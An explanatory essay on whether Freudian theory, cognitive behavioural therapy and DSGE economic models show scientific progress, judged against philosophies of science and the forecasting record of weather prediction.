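# Whether Psychology and Macroeconomics Progress as Physics and Chemistry Do

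## The three theories in dispute and the charge against them

Psychology is the study of mind and behaviour, and macroeconomics is the study of whole economies, including their growth, recessions, inflation and unemployment. Both took much of their method from the natural sciences, and critics have long asked whether they progress as physics and chemistry do. Both sides of the debate keep returning to three bodies of work: Sigmund Freud's theory of the unconscious; cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a widely used talking treatment for depression and anxiety; and dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, a family of mathematical models of the economy. Critics say that decades of work on all three have produced new vocabulary but little new power to predict or explain. Defenders answer that the work has brought progress, or that nobody should judge the study of people by the standards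 of physics.

### Freudian theory

Freud (1856–1939) was a Viennese neurologist who could not find enough neurological patients to make a living, so he began treating people with hysteria, who had symptoms such as paralysis that looked like the effects of brain injury but had no injury. An older colleague, Josef Breuer, had treated one such patient by hypnotising her and having her recall upsetting events she had forgotten, after which her symptoms went away. Freud could not hypnotise everyone, and Fancher (1998) recounts in *Commentary on "The Origin and Development of Psychoanalysis"* that he eventually asked wide-awake patients to say whatever came to mind, however silly or embarrassing, a procedure he called free association.

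The patients found this hard, and Freud built the theory on that difficulty. In *The Origin and Development of Psychoanalysis* (1910), his published lectures at Clark University, he reasoned that some force must be keeping the memories out of consciousness ("resistance"), and that the same force must have pushed them out originally ("repression"). In his account, the force pushed out a wish that conflicted with the patient's own moral standards. The wish survived unconsciously and came back in disguise as the symptom.

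One of Freud's patients was a young woman who, at her dead sister's bedside, had thought for an instant that her brother-in-law was now free to marry her. She forgot the thought and fell ill. By Freud's account, she recalled the scene with great emotion during treatment and recovered. Freud compared repression to throwing a heckler out of a lecture hall and putting chairs against the door. The heckler keeps shouting and banging outside, and eventually someone has to go out and negotiate with him. In this analogy, treatment is the negotiation. Once the wish is conscious, the patient can accept it, turn it towards some higher aim, or deliberately reject it.

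Freud thought that an adult shock could not produce symptoms alone, because the power to produce them came from repressed wishes of early childhood, which he took to be sexual in a very broad sense. He called the Oedipus complex, a child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other, "the nuclear complex of every neurosis". Neurosis was the general term for hysteria and similar disorders.

These strong claims amount to predictions that analysis of any neurosis will lead back to childhood, and that the symptoms will go only when the patient has recovered the buried material. Freud did sometimes revise his views in response to bad results. In 1896 he announced that hysteria required actual sexual abuse in childhood. By late 1897 he doubted it, partly because, as Fancher notes, recovering such memories too often brought no relief. But under the theory that replaced it, the memories might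 record a wish rather than an event, which is much harder to check.

### Cognitive behavioural therapy

CBT grew out of Aaron Beck's failed attempt to confirm Freud. Beck, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, had trained as a psychoanalyst and wanted to make psychoanalysis more acceptable to other scientists. Analysts held that depressed people are unconsciously enraged at those close to them and turn the rage on themselves. Freud had regarded dreams as the royal road to the unconscious, so Beck rated the dreams of depressed and non-depressed patients for hostility. In *How an anomalous finding led to a new system of psychotherapy*, Beck (2006) recalls that he fully expected to confirm the theory but found less hostility in the depressed patients' dreams. In those dreams, other people rejected, deserted or thwarted them, and they described their waking lives the same way.

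Beck concluded that the gloomy picture needed no hidden cause. Depressed people feel hopeless because they believe that they are defective and that the future is bleak, and what feeds the belief is a stream of fast, barely noticed "automatic thoughts" that put the worst reading on ordinary events. Someone whose friend walks past without a greeting thinks "nobody likes me", and feels and acts accordingly. (This is Beck's own telling, some four decades on, and is probably tidier than what happened.)

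A course of treatment for depression usually lasts 10 to 20 sessions. The patient and therapist agree on realistic goals. They also set an agenda at the start of each session, according to Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy (CBT)*. They pick out thoughts and habits that seem unrealistic or unhelpful and test them against the evidence. The patient then tries out changes at home and reports back at the next session. The eventual aim, according to South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Cognitive behavioural therapy*, is for the patient to keep using these skills after the course ends. The "behavioural" in the name comes from behaviour therapy, which works directly on habits. Beck borrowed its structured sessions and its emphasis on measuring results.

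CBT therefore involves two claims: that the treatment relieves depression, and that it does so by correcting distorted thinking. A trial may support the first without showing whether the second is true.

### DSGE models

In the 1960s economists forecast the economy with large Keynesian models, named after John Maynard Keynes, who traced slumps to a shortage of spending. Each model was a long list of equations whose numbers, such as how much consumption rises with income, were estimated from past statistics. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Macroeconomics is still in its infancy*, likens the approach to a giant spreadsheet of correlations. But these correlations depend on people's expectations, which change when policy does. Households that spent most of every past tax cut may save the next one if they think it is temporary. During the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were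 high at the same time and much of the conventional wisdom looked wrong, economists such as Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott set out to rebuild the subject from the decisions of individuals.

The result was the DSGE model. The modeller starts with households and firms that have goals and plan ahead, puts them in markets that must all balance at once ("general equilibrium"), follows them through time ("dynamic") and hits them with random disturbances, such as a drop in productivity ("stochastic"). These assumptions determine the path of output, wages and prices. In the version that Finn Kydland and Prescott published in 1982, recessions came from slowdowns in productivity growth, and cutting interest rates could do nothing about them. Few macroeconomists now believe that. The "New Keynesian" models that came next keep most of the mathematics but let prices and wages adjust slowly, which gives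 the central bank some real influence. They have become standard. Blanchard (2025) observes in *Convergence?* that since the mid-2000s every general equilibrium model in one leading macroeconomics annual has had a DSGE-like structure.

Economists hoped to build a model that a central bank could use to work out what would happen under a policy nobody had tried. Central banks also use such models for a different task, forecasting.

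### The charge

Critics say that each generation of physicists and chemists predicts things the last one could not, and that outsiders can check those predictions. Even weather forecasting, which applies physics to a system that is very hard to predict, has improved so much that a four-day forecast is now as accurate as a one-day forecast was 30 years ago, a comparison that Timothy Taylor brings up in the blog Conversable Economist. The critics see no such progress in psychology or macroeconomics. They say patients get better at about the same rate whether therapists talk about repressed wishes, as psychoanalysts did, or automatic thoughts, as cognitive therapists do. They also say recessions still surprise economists, even though models of optimising households have replaced the old spreadsheets.

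The science writer John Horgan has argued the psychological half of this case since the 1990s. Horgan (2024), in *Why Freud Still Isn't Dead*, argues that old theories die only when better ones replace them, that Freud's survives because nothing has clearly beaten it, and that all talk therapies, including CBT, yield roughly the same results. Horgan is harsher in Scientific American's *Why Buddha Isn't Dead*, which compares psychoanalysis to phlogiston, the substance early chemists believed burning things gave off. Horgan adds that its successors are phlogiston too, and that a genuine science of the mind does not yet exist. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni has made a related complaint about the field's research. Freud's survival is weak evidence on its own, since Horgan also thinks Freud a wonderful writer, and people keep reading wonderful writers regardless of what research finds. The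 equal results of rival therapies, if they are real, are much stronger evidence against progress in psychology.

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, also invokes phlogiston in his case against DSGE models. He uses it as a name for the productivity "shocks" that drive the early models. In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, Romer (2016) complains that there is no independent evidence for these sudden losses of productivity and no sensible account of what one would be. He also complains that modellers have since added more invisible forces, including one he calls a troll, which makes random changes to wages, and another he calls a gremlin, which does the same to prices.

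Romer's test case is the deflation that began in 1979, when Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve. The Fed raised its interest rate to about five percentage points above inflation, two recessions followed, and inflation fell. Yet when Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters fitted a much-praised DSGE model to data that include those years, they attributed only a small fraction of the movements in output and inflation to monetary policy shocks. A "shock" in such a model is a departure from the central bank's usual rule, so policy as a whole can matter even if shocks explain little. The result is still awkward, because the Fed plainly did depart from its usual conduct in this episode. Romer sees "more than three decades of intellectual regress", and admits that his view is far gloomier than almost anyone else's in the profession.

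Noah Smith makes the more mundane complaint that DSGE models forecast badly, in many cases worse than a simple rule that predicts each quantity from its own previous value, as Noahpinion reports. An older post, Noahpinion (2013), adds that each model matches some facts and misses others, so models multiply and economists have little basis for choosing among them. The same post grants that older kinds of model also forecast poorly, which makes this a charge of stagnation rather than the decline Romer describes. Econlib's *Macroeconomics at 100* repeats Milton Friedman's 1975 remark that a few hundred years of macroeconomics had got only "one derivative beyond Hume". David Hume wrote about money and prices in the 18th century, and the extra derivative is the step from studying the effects of rising prices to studying the effects of rising inflation.

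### The defence

The best reply begins with trial results. Freud ran no trials, but Beck tested cognitive therapy against imipramine, an antidepressant, and the therapy did better both at the end of treatment and a year later. In a later trial with people who had attempted suicide, 24% of those given ten sessions of the therapy tried again within 18 months, compared with 42% of the control group. The Lasker Foundation gave Beck its 2006 award for clinical research, and its citation, *Beck, Aaron*, praised the rigour of these tests as much as the idea behind them.

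Macroeconomists can cite less in their defence, though Taylor notes that almost every central bank in the rich countries now works with a New Keynesian model, and Blanchard thinks the field may have a claim to be a mature science. *You Can't Break the Laws of Economics* (Albrecht, 2025) argues that simple economics predicts real events surprisingly well, but this is a defence of elementary economics, and DSGE models are complex.

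Gregory Mankiw, a Harvard economist, argues that economics is a science because of its method. In *Is Economics a Science?*, a pair of letters to the Wall Street Journal by Mankiw and Luskin (2025), Mankiw wrote that scientists observe the world, form theories, collect data and reject the theories that fail, and that they can do this for gross domestic product just as for falling apples. That may be true, but a field could follow this method faithfully for fifty years and still make little progress, which is what the critics allege.

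Other defenders reject the comparison with physics. Nothing in physics chooses or innovates, as Jag Bhalla points out in Scientific American's *Is Economics More Like History Than Physics?*, and nobody can rerun an economy with one thing changed. Taylor adds that when macroeconomists learn something, central banks and large firms act on it, and the finding then no longer quite describes the economy. In the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests comparing Freud with Adam Smith and David Ricardo, who built broad frameworks for thinking about economic life, rather than with Darwin. Gelman does not offer this as an excuse, since a framework can still turn out to be useless.

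Anyone who argues in defence that people are too changeable to predict cannot also take credit for predicting them, yet central banks publish numerical forecasts.

### Different kinds of thing, different measurements

Some of the confusion comes from judging Freud's theory, CBT and DSGE models as if they were the same kind of thing. Freud offered a theory of how the mind works, along with a treatment. CBT is primarily a treatment. A DSGE model is a set of equations that produces numbers. A treatment can work even if its inventor was wrong about why, and a theory of the mind might be true without curing anyone. A model might estimate the effect of an interest-rate rise fairly accurately and still miss next year's recession because nobody foresaw the bank failure that caused it. The three therefore need different tests, and the numbers people quote in the argument differ for that reason.

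Trials of treatments usually report an *effect size*, the difference between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If treated patients average 14 on a depression questionnaire after therapy, untreated patients average 18, and the standard deviation is 8, the effect size is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare trials that used different questionnaires.

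Economic forecasters more often report the *root mean squared error*, or RMSE, which is the square root of the average squared miss. If someone forecasts inflation for four years and misses by 1, 1, 1 and 3 percentage points, the squared misses add up to 12 and average 3, so the RMSE is the square root of 3, or about 1.7 points. Someone who misses by 1.5 points every year has the same average miss but an RMSE of only 1.5, because squaring gives larger misses more weight.

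A low RMSE means little if the model is tested on the data used to build it. An *out-of-sample forecast* is a prediction of data that was not used to build the model. Suppose unemployment was 5%, 6% and 8% in three successive years. A parabola fits all three points exactly and predicts 11% for the fourth year. If the true figure is 7%, the parabola is off by four percentage points, while a guess that unemployment would stay at 8% is off by one. A DSGE model has many more adjustable parts than a parabola, and the data available for fitting it contain less information than their volume suggests, because one month's unemployment is so similar to the last. A DSGE model can therefore easily be made to match past data closely.

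Freud's case histories have a similar weakness. Freud already knew that the young woman had fallen ill after her sister's death when he explained why. Beck's dream study was a harder test of Freudian theory, because Beck had a definite expectation about the dreams before rating them, and the ratings did not bear it out.

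## What would count as progress, and how to measure it

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on the difference between a test whose result could support or contradict a theory, like Beck's dream study, and an explanation fitted to the facts afterwards. Other philosophers have since offered rival accounts, and psychology and macroeconomics look better by some of these accounts than by others.

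### Theories that could turn out wrong

Popper (1962), in *Science*, recalls Vienna in 1919, when students were discussing Einstein's theory of gravity alongside the theories of Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler, another Viennese psychologist. Einstein's theory implied that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should look as if they had moved slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides them, but Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed them during an eclipse that year, and astronomers could compare the pictures with others taken at night. Had the shift been absent, Popper says, the theory would have been refuted. (Popper admits in a footnote that older physics already gives about half the shift, if one treats light as a stream of particles. So the size of the shift mattered as well as its existence.)

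Popper concluded that confirming examples are easy to find for nearly any theory if one looks for them. He held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called *falsifiability*, and that a theory is better the more it rules out. He could think of no behaviour that Freud's theory ruled out, so he placed it outside science, though he allowed that much of it might one day become part of a testable psychology.

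Falsifiability distinguishes science from non-science but does not measure progress, since a falsifiable theory can still be false. For Popper, a field progresses when its newer theories make riskier predictions than its older ones and those predictions survive testing. Romer's complaint about DSGE models is Popperian in spirit, because a model rules out very little if modellers can add another unobserved shock whenever its predictions fail.

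Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, thought Popper had mistaken rare events like the eclipse expedition for ordinary science. In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), Kuhn pointed out that astrologers made many definite predictions that failed, and admitted the failures. They blamed poor astronomical tables and uncertain birth times, much as doctors and weather forecasters blame the complexity of their subjects. But they could learn nothing from any one failure, because it had too many possible causes. An astronomer whose planet was in the wrong place could recheck old observations or adjust the geometry, and colleagues could judge whether the correction worked. Kuhn called this puzzle-solving and thought it a surer mark of science than testing. He compared the psychoanalysis of his day to the medicine of a century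 earlier, a craft with rules of thumb but no research puzzles.

Puzzle-solving requires a shared framework, or "paradigm", because people must agree on what a solution looks like. Kuhn observes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that people who deny progress in philosophy mean that there are still Aristotelians, not that the Aristotelians have made no progress. In psychotherapy, analysts and cognitive therapists likewise still disagree about what causes depression. Macroeconomics is closer to the natural sciences in this respect because its modellers widely share the DSGE structure. But agreement is questionable evidence of progress if, as Kuhn also thinks, any group with common premises, including theologians, will regard its own successful work as progress.

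In a postscript written in 1969, Kuhn proposes a test quite close to the standard the critics use. He says that an observer shown two theories from the same line of descent, with no stake in either, could usually pick out the later one by the accuracy of its predictions, especially numerical ones, and by the number of different problems it solved.

### New facts and patches

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to keep Popper's emphasis on prediction while accepting that scientists hold on to theories that conflict with the evidence. When Newton published his theory of gravity, people knew that it got the moon's motion wrong. Astronomers learned in 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than the theory predicts, but they kept the theory until Einstein's accounted for the drift in 1915.

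In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) judges whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a "hard core" that its members refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions they are willing to change. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the laws and checks other assumptions, such as how the atmosphere bends light. The Newtonian might also suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on the first one, and calculate where that planet must be.

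Astronomers can test that proposal by pointing a telescope at the calculated spot, which distinguishes it from the patching that Popper disliked, though the two may sound alike. Lakatos bases his definition of progress on this kind of test. He considers a series of theories, each of which adds something to deal with a fact the last one got wrong. The series is *progressive* if each new version also predicts some new fact that earlier knowledge made unlikely, and if observation confirms some of these predictions. Otherwise it is *degenerating*. Lakatos's favourite example is Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. Lakatos says that Halley got it right to the minute. Halley in fact predicted a return around the end of 1758, which is still impressive. Marxists, by contrast, explained after the event why the first socialist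 revolution had happened in backward Russia, and their explanation led to no successful new prediction.

Lakatos argues in his essay in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume that Freud's followers, like Marx's, have a unified programme but always add to it after the facts are known. In 1897 Freud decided that his patients were remembering a wish rather than abuse. For Lakatos, this change would count as progress only if it had led to a new prediction that came true. The New Keynesians made the central bank matter in their models by letting prices adjust slowly, but most people already believed that central banks mattered. To pass the same test, their change must also have led to a correct prediction that nobody had expected.

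Lakatos had a different objection to much of social psychology, which he thought consisted of unconnected adjustments propped up by statistics. He drew on the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had noticed that better measurement makes it harder for theories to pass tests in physics and easier in psychology. A physical theory usually predicts a number, so a more precise instrument can detect smaller errors in the prediction. A psychological theory often predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ at least slightly, so a large enough sample will nearly always reveal a difference, and even a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction correctly.

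Lakatos thought new programmes may need decades. He also thought a theory is not refuted until there is a better one, which is close to Horgan's explanation of why Freud survives. But Lakatos set no deadline, so a defender of psychoanalysis or DSGE models can always ask for more time.

### Problems, truth, knowledge and understanding

The American philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) argues in *The Philosophy of Progress* that truth cannot be a sensible aim for science, because we cannot tell whether a theory is true or even whether it is closer to the truth than its rivals. He therefore defines progress without reference to truth, saying that science progresses when later theories solve more of the important problems than earlier ones did, even if they lose some of the earlier successes. For Laudan, a theory solves a problem if a description of the thing to be explained follows logically from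 the theory and the starting conditions. The problems may be conceptual as well as empirical, according to a summary of his views in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*.

Laudan's account is probably the most favourable to DSGE models. An economist could grant that they forecast no better than the old Keynesian models and still claim progress, because they address the problem of how people change their behaviour when policy changes, which the old models left out. But somebody has to decide how much that problem matters compared with forecasting the next recession, and Laudan concedes that his theory still needs clear rules for counting and weighing problems. He had also not worked out a version for statistical problems, where a theory only makes an outcome more likely. Most findings about therapy and recessions are of this kind.

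The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto keeps truth as the aim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress from apparent progress. A traveller to San Francisco makes progress as the remaining distance shrinks, but without a map has to guess that distance from whatever signs there are. A theory might likewise move closer to the truth without anyone knowing. Laudan thinks it irrational to pursue a goal that nobody could recognise on reaching it, while Niiniluoto thinks reasonable indicators are enough. Niiniluoto seems right, but measuring progress then depends on the indicators, and successful prediction is the obvious one.

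Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, defines progress as the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Rowbottom (2010), in *What scientific progress is not*, objects that a change of belief can be progressive before anyone has justified it, and that even false beliefs may promote progress. Beck's story may be an example, since an apparently false belief about buried rage led to the study from which cognitive therapy grew. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, instead proposes that a field progresses when its scientists understand more, meaning that they grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world than before. The disagreement matters for CBT. A sound trial showing that the treatment relieves depression adds to knowledge even if nobody can say why it works or which patients it will help, but in that case it adds much less to understanding.

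The accounts would send an investigator to look for rather different things:

| Progress means | In Freudian theory | In CBT | In DSGE models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving risky tests (Popper) | A result that analysts agree beforehand would sink the theory, and that does not turn up | Trials that could have shown recovery without any change in thinking, and did not | Paths of output or inflation that the model rules out, and that do not occur |
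| Solving puzzles (Kuhn) | Failed analyses that lead to a definite correction of the method | Failed treatments that lead to a revised technique | Misfits with the data that modellers resolve to their colleagues' satisfaction |
| Predicting new facts (Lakatos) | A fact about patients that nobody suspected before the theory | A fact about depression that rival theories made unlikely | Something each new assumption predicts beyond what modellers added it to fit |
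| Solving more important problems (Laudan) | Symptoms that neurologists could not explain | Patients whom earlier treatments did not help | Policy questions that the older models could not handle |
| Getting closer to the truth (Niiniluoto) | Independent signs that repression happens | Independent signs that gloomy thoughts cause depression | Assumptions about households and firms that match direct observation |
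| Accumulating knowledge (Bird) | Well-supported findings about unconscious wishes | Well-supported findings about who recovers | Well-supported findings about the effects of policy |
| Understanding more (Dellsén) | An ability to say who will fall ill, and why | An ability to say what in the treatment works, and why | An ability to say what an untried policy would do, and why |

### Prediction, explanation and practical results

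Several of these accounts combine standards of progress that a theory can meet separately, such as accurate prediction and truth. In the second century, the astronomer Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and had the planets move on small circles whose centres moved along larger ones. His system was wrong, but astronomers used it to calculate planetary positions with useful accuracy for more than a thousand years. Later, in the sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe had the planets circle the sun while the sun circled the Earth. As Kuhn notes, this was geometrically equivalent to Copernicus's system, in which the Earth moves, so astronomers could not use the planets' positions to decide between the two.

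Evolutionary biology is the usual example of the reverse case, explanation without forecasting. Natural selection explains why whales have the remnants of hip bones, but a biologist in the age of the dinosaurs could not have forecast whales. Kuhn remarks that requiring a science's conclusions to follow strictly from its premises would exclude the theory of evolution and much of geology. Biologists do make risky predictions, though, about what they will find rather than what will happen. Palaeontologists looked in Arctic rocks of about the right age for a creature between fish and land animals, and in 2004 they found one, which they named Tiktaalik. Lakatos deliberately used "prediction" broadly enough to include discoveries about the past. A field that cannot forecast may therefore still have testable explanations, so "we explain, we don't predict" is a poor excuse for lacking them.

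Practical success is a different measure from understanding, and either can come first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it reduces pain and inflammation. With sickle-cell disease, understanding came first. Linus Pauling and colleagues traced the disease to abnormal haemoglobin in 1949, and regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for it in 2023. CBT could, like aspirin, have come before the understanding, if it works for reasons its inventor got wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes technological progress from progress in knowledge for this reason, although one often leads to the other.

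### The critics' argument

One can set out the critics' case as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A science that progresses predicts better over time.
2. Physics and chemistry predict better over time.
3. Psychology and macroeconomics, or at least the three bodies of work in dispute, do not.
4. So they do not progress comparably.

If the first premise is strictly true, the first and third together imply that psychology and macroeconomics are not progressing at all. The second only adds the contrast with physics and chemistry. Critics who want to conclude that the two fields merely lag behind need only a weaker first premise, that better prediction is one important kind of progress.

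A defender can challenge the first premise by citing evolutionary biology or Dellsén's definition, which accepts explanation as well as prediction. Laudan adds that in many periods of scientific history, people gave little weight to surprising predictions. But a central bank that publishes forecasts, or a therapist who tells patients they will probably feel better in twenty weeks, can rely less on this defence.

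The second premise is true of eclipses and of chemical reactions in a clean flask, but less obviously true of where a falling leaf will land. According to Kuhn, natural scientists mostly work on problems they have good reason to think they can solve, which is a reason to expect their record to look flattering. He says social scientists more often choose problems because they matter, such as the causes of the business cycle. A fair comparison would be between economists and people who apply physics to systems they cannot isolate or control, such as the atmosphere.

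The third premise is a factual claim, and most of the evidence in the dispute bears on it. It is also ambiguous, because it could be about a whole field or only one part of it. If DSGE models forecast no better than they did twenty years ago while economists using other methods had improved, macroeconomics would have progressed but DSGE models would not. Poor results for Freud's theories would be weak evidence about the psychology of vision.

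The word "comparably" in the conclusion is also ambiguous, because it could refer to how accurate a field is or to how fast it is improving. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) criticises Laudan's suggestion that it is rational to work in whichever research tradition has the highest *rate* of progress. Which field has the higher rate can depend on how progress is measured. Suppose that on a scale where 0 means no better than a simple rule and 1 means perfect, one field moves from 0.10 to 0.40 in thirty years while another moves from 0.95 to 0.97. The first has gained fifteen times as much, but it has removed only a third of its remaining error (from 0.90 to 0.60), while the second has removed two-fifths (from 0.05 to 0.03). Both descriptions are correct, so a critic and a defender could each choose the one they preferred.

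### Judging a forecasting record

The scale in that example is the *skill score*. To calculate it, one needs the forecaster's mean squared error, which is the RMSE before taking the square root, and the same figure for a simple rule, the *baseline*:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's mean squared error ÷ baseline's mean squared error)

A forecaster who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

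The division matters because forecast errors shrink when the thing being forecast varies less. Suppose annual economic growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points in one period and 1.5 in a later one, while the RMSE of economists' forecasts falls from 2.0 to 1.2. Their typical error has fallen by 40%. But a baseline forecast that predicts the period's average growth every year has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation, so its error has also fallen by 40%. The ratio of the economists' RMSE to the baseline's is 0.8 in both periods. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 both times, which means the economists got no better at forecasting growth, even though it became easier to forecast.

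The skill score can also rise while errors grow. If the standard deviation then rose to 3.0 and the RMSE to 2.1, the economists' errors would be much larger than before, but their skill score would have gone up to 0.51.

The choice of baseline can change the score a great deal. If growth in one year is uncorrelated with growth in the next, the rule "same as last year" has twice the mean squared error of always guessing the average. Measured against that rule, the economists in the first period would score 0.68 instead of 0.36 for the same forecasts. But nobody knows a period's average until the period is over, so a fairer baseline is the average of earlier years.

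Comparisons must also use the same *forecast horizon*, which is how far ahead a forecast looks. A forecast of this year's growth made in November is nearly a report of what has happened, so it isn't comparable with one made in January of last year. Suppose that 80% of any departure from average growth carries over into the next year, and that the rest of next year's departure is unpredictable. (Real growth is less persistent.) Someone who understood such an economy perfectly would score 0.64 against the average one year ahead, 0.41 two years ahead and only 0.17 four years ahead.

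Further research would not raise those scores, because chance sets the limit. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, even the perfect forecaster would have an RMSE of 1.5 at one year. Economists who scored 0.36 would be more than halfway to the best possible result, though they would look mediocre to anyone who assumed that the best possible score was 1. This supports the defenders, but it is slightly risky to rely on, because nobody knows where the limit lies for an actual economy. Some of what looks like chance is ignorance, as with a storm that surprised a forecaster in 1900 but would be visible on satellite pictures today.

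People also misremember what they expected. Before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. This *hindsight bias* makes economists' and therapists' memories of what they expected nearly useless as evidence of their foresight. Agreeing beforehand on what would refute a theory, as Popper demanded, protects well against it.

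A fair track record therefore includes all the forecasts that someone wrote down and dated before the event, and that were precise enough to be wrong. An economist who predicts a recession every year will eventually be right, and will look skilled if we count only the correct forecast. Statistical agencies also revise growth figures long after first publishing them, so testing an old model on today's data may give it information that no forecaster had at the time.

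Judging a treatment, like judging a forecast, requires a fair baseline. Many depressed people get better without help, so a therapist's recovery rate means little until we know how similar patients did without the therapy. A new therapy will usually look better against a waiting list than against an hour a week with a sympathetic listener. If researchers in one decade used waiting lists and researchers in the next used listeners, the effect size could fall even though the therapy had improved.

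Economists also have too few cases. A therapist can treat hundreds of patients, but the United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. One generation of economists might predict two recessions and the next only one, and the difference could easily be luck.

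## What the record of physics and chemistry looks like

Weather forecasters make predictions for the whole globe every day, find out within days whether they were right, and have kept comparable accuracy scores since the early 1980s. For testing the claim that physics gets better at predicting over time, their record is therefore more useful than a famous success such as the 1919 eclipse observations.

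### A day per decade

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) scores its forecasts largely on how well they predict the height at which air pressure drops to 500 hectopascals, about half its sea-level value. That height averages roughly 5.5 kilometres, and a map of its variations shows where the big weather systems are. Forecasters subtract the normal height for the place and season from both the predicted and actual heights, then correlate the two sets of differences. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet count a correlation above 60% as useful and above 80% as highly accurate.

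Weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. Timothy Taylor describes the same trend over thirty years, comparing four-day and one-day forecasts.

Scores could also rise because the weather became easier to predict. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001) checked this in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*. ECMWF tests each upgrade before adopting it, so they added up the gains measured in those trials and compared the total with the improvement in daily forecasts. Over four years, the typical error of a one-day forecast of the 500-hectopascal height fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the northern hemisphere and from 19.7 to 10.7 in the southern. The trials implied almost exactly those figures, so the improvement came from the upgrades.

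None of this required new fundamental laws. Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed at the start of the twentieth century that one could calculate the weather from the known physics of moving air and heat. Later scientists had to work out how to represent clouds and other things too small for a model's grid, and how to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere from patchy observations. A method that ECMWF adopted in 1997 adjusts the forecast's starting state until a short run of the model fits the observations made over several hours. It helped most in the southern hemisphere, where there are few weather balloons and forecasters depend on satellites.

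Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to estimate how much different factors had contributed to better forecasts. They used forecasts that ECMWF had made for past decades with one unchanging system, so that only the available observations differed from year to year. They attributed most of the overall gain to better models and a large part to better starting states around 2000. Extra observations contributed less, though the data began after satellites were already in use. Bauer and colleagues doubt that these contributions can be separated cleanly, because a better model also extracts more from each observation.

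The contribution of computing is even harder to separate from that of theory. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that the average error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, and that computing power accounted statistically for 73–94% of the improvement in forecasts three to seven days ahead. Theory's contribution is not limited to the remainder, because computing power and scientific knowledge both grew throughout the period, and much of the knowledge could not be used until machines were fast enough to apply it. Each further reduction of a third of a degree in the error took about ten times as much computing power.

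Progress has not been smooth either. ECMWF once investigated a period when upgrades did well in trials but its main score stayed flat. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, again saw no clear recent gain in one headline score, partly because some years are harder to forecast than others. But ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that 2025 brought the largest improvement in over a decade relative to an older system that ECMWF keeps unchanged for comparison.

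How much forecasts have improved also depends on what is being forecast. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports that errors in five-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 kilometres up have fallen by 40% since 1985. For the temperature near the ground, which most people care about, they have fallen by 25% in thirty years.

### Forecasts from AI

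Since 2023 ECMWF has also run models that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, rather than solving the equations of physics. Haiden and colleagues put these models' lead over ECMWF's physics-based model at about a third of a forecast day, or some three years of progress at the old rate.

The gains are larger for hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts of a storm's path, or track, against a simple statistical rule that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but knows nothing about the surrounding atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in the Center's *Forecast Verification Report*, found that errors in its Atlantic forecasts for one to three days ahead had dropped by about 75% in two decades. In 2025 its two-day track errors were 72% smaller than the rule's. (The Center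 compares average errors rather than squared ones. On the squared-error scale used for skill scores earlier, 72% would be roughly 0.92.)

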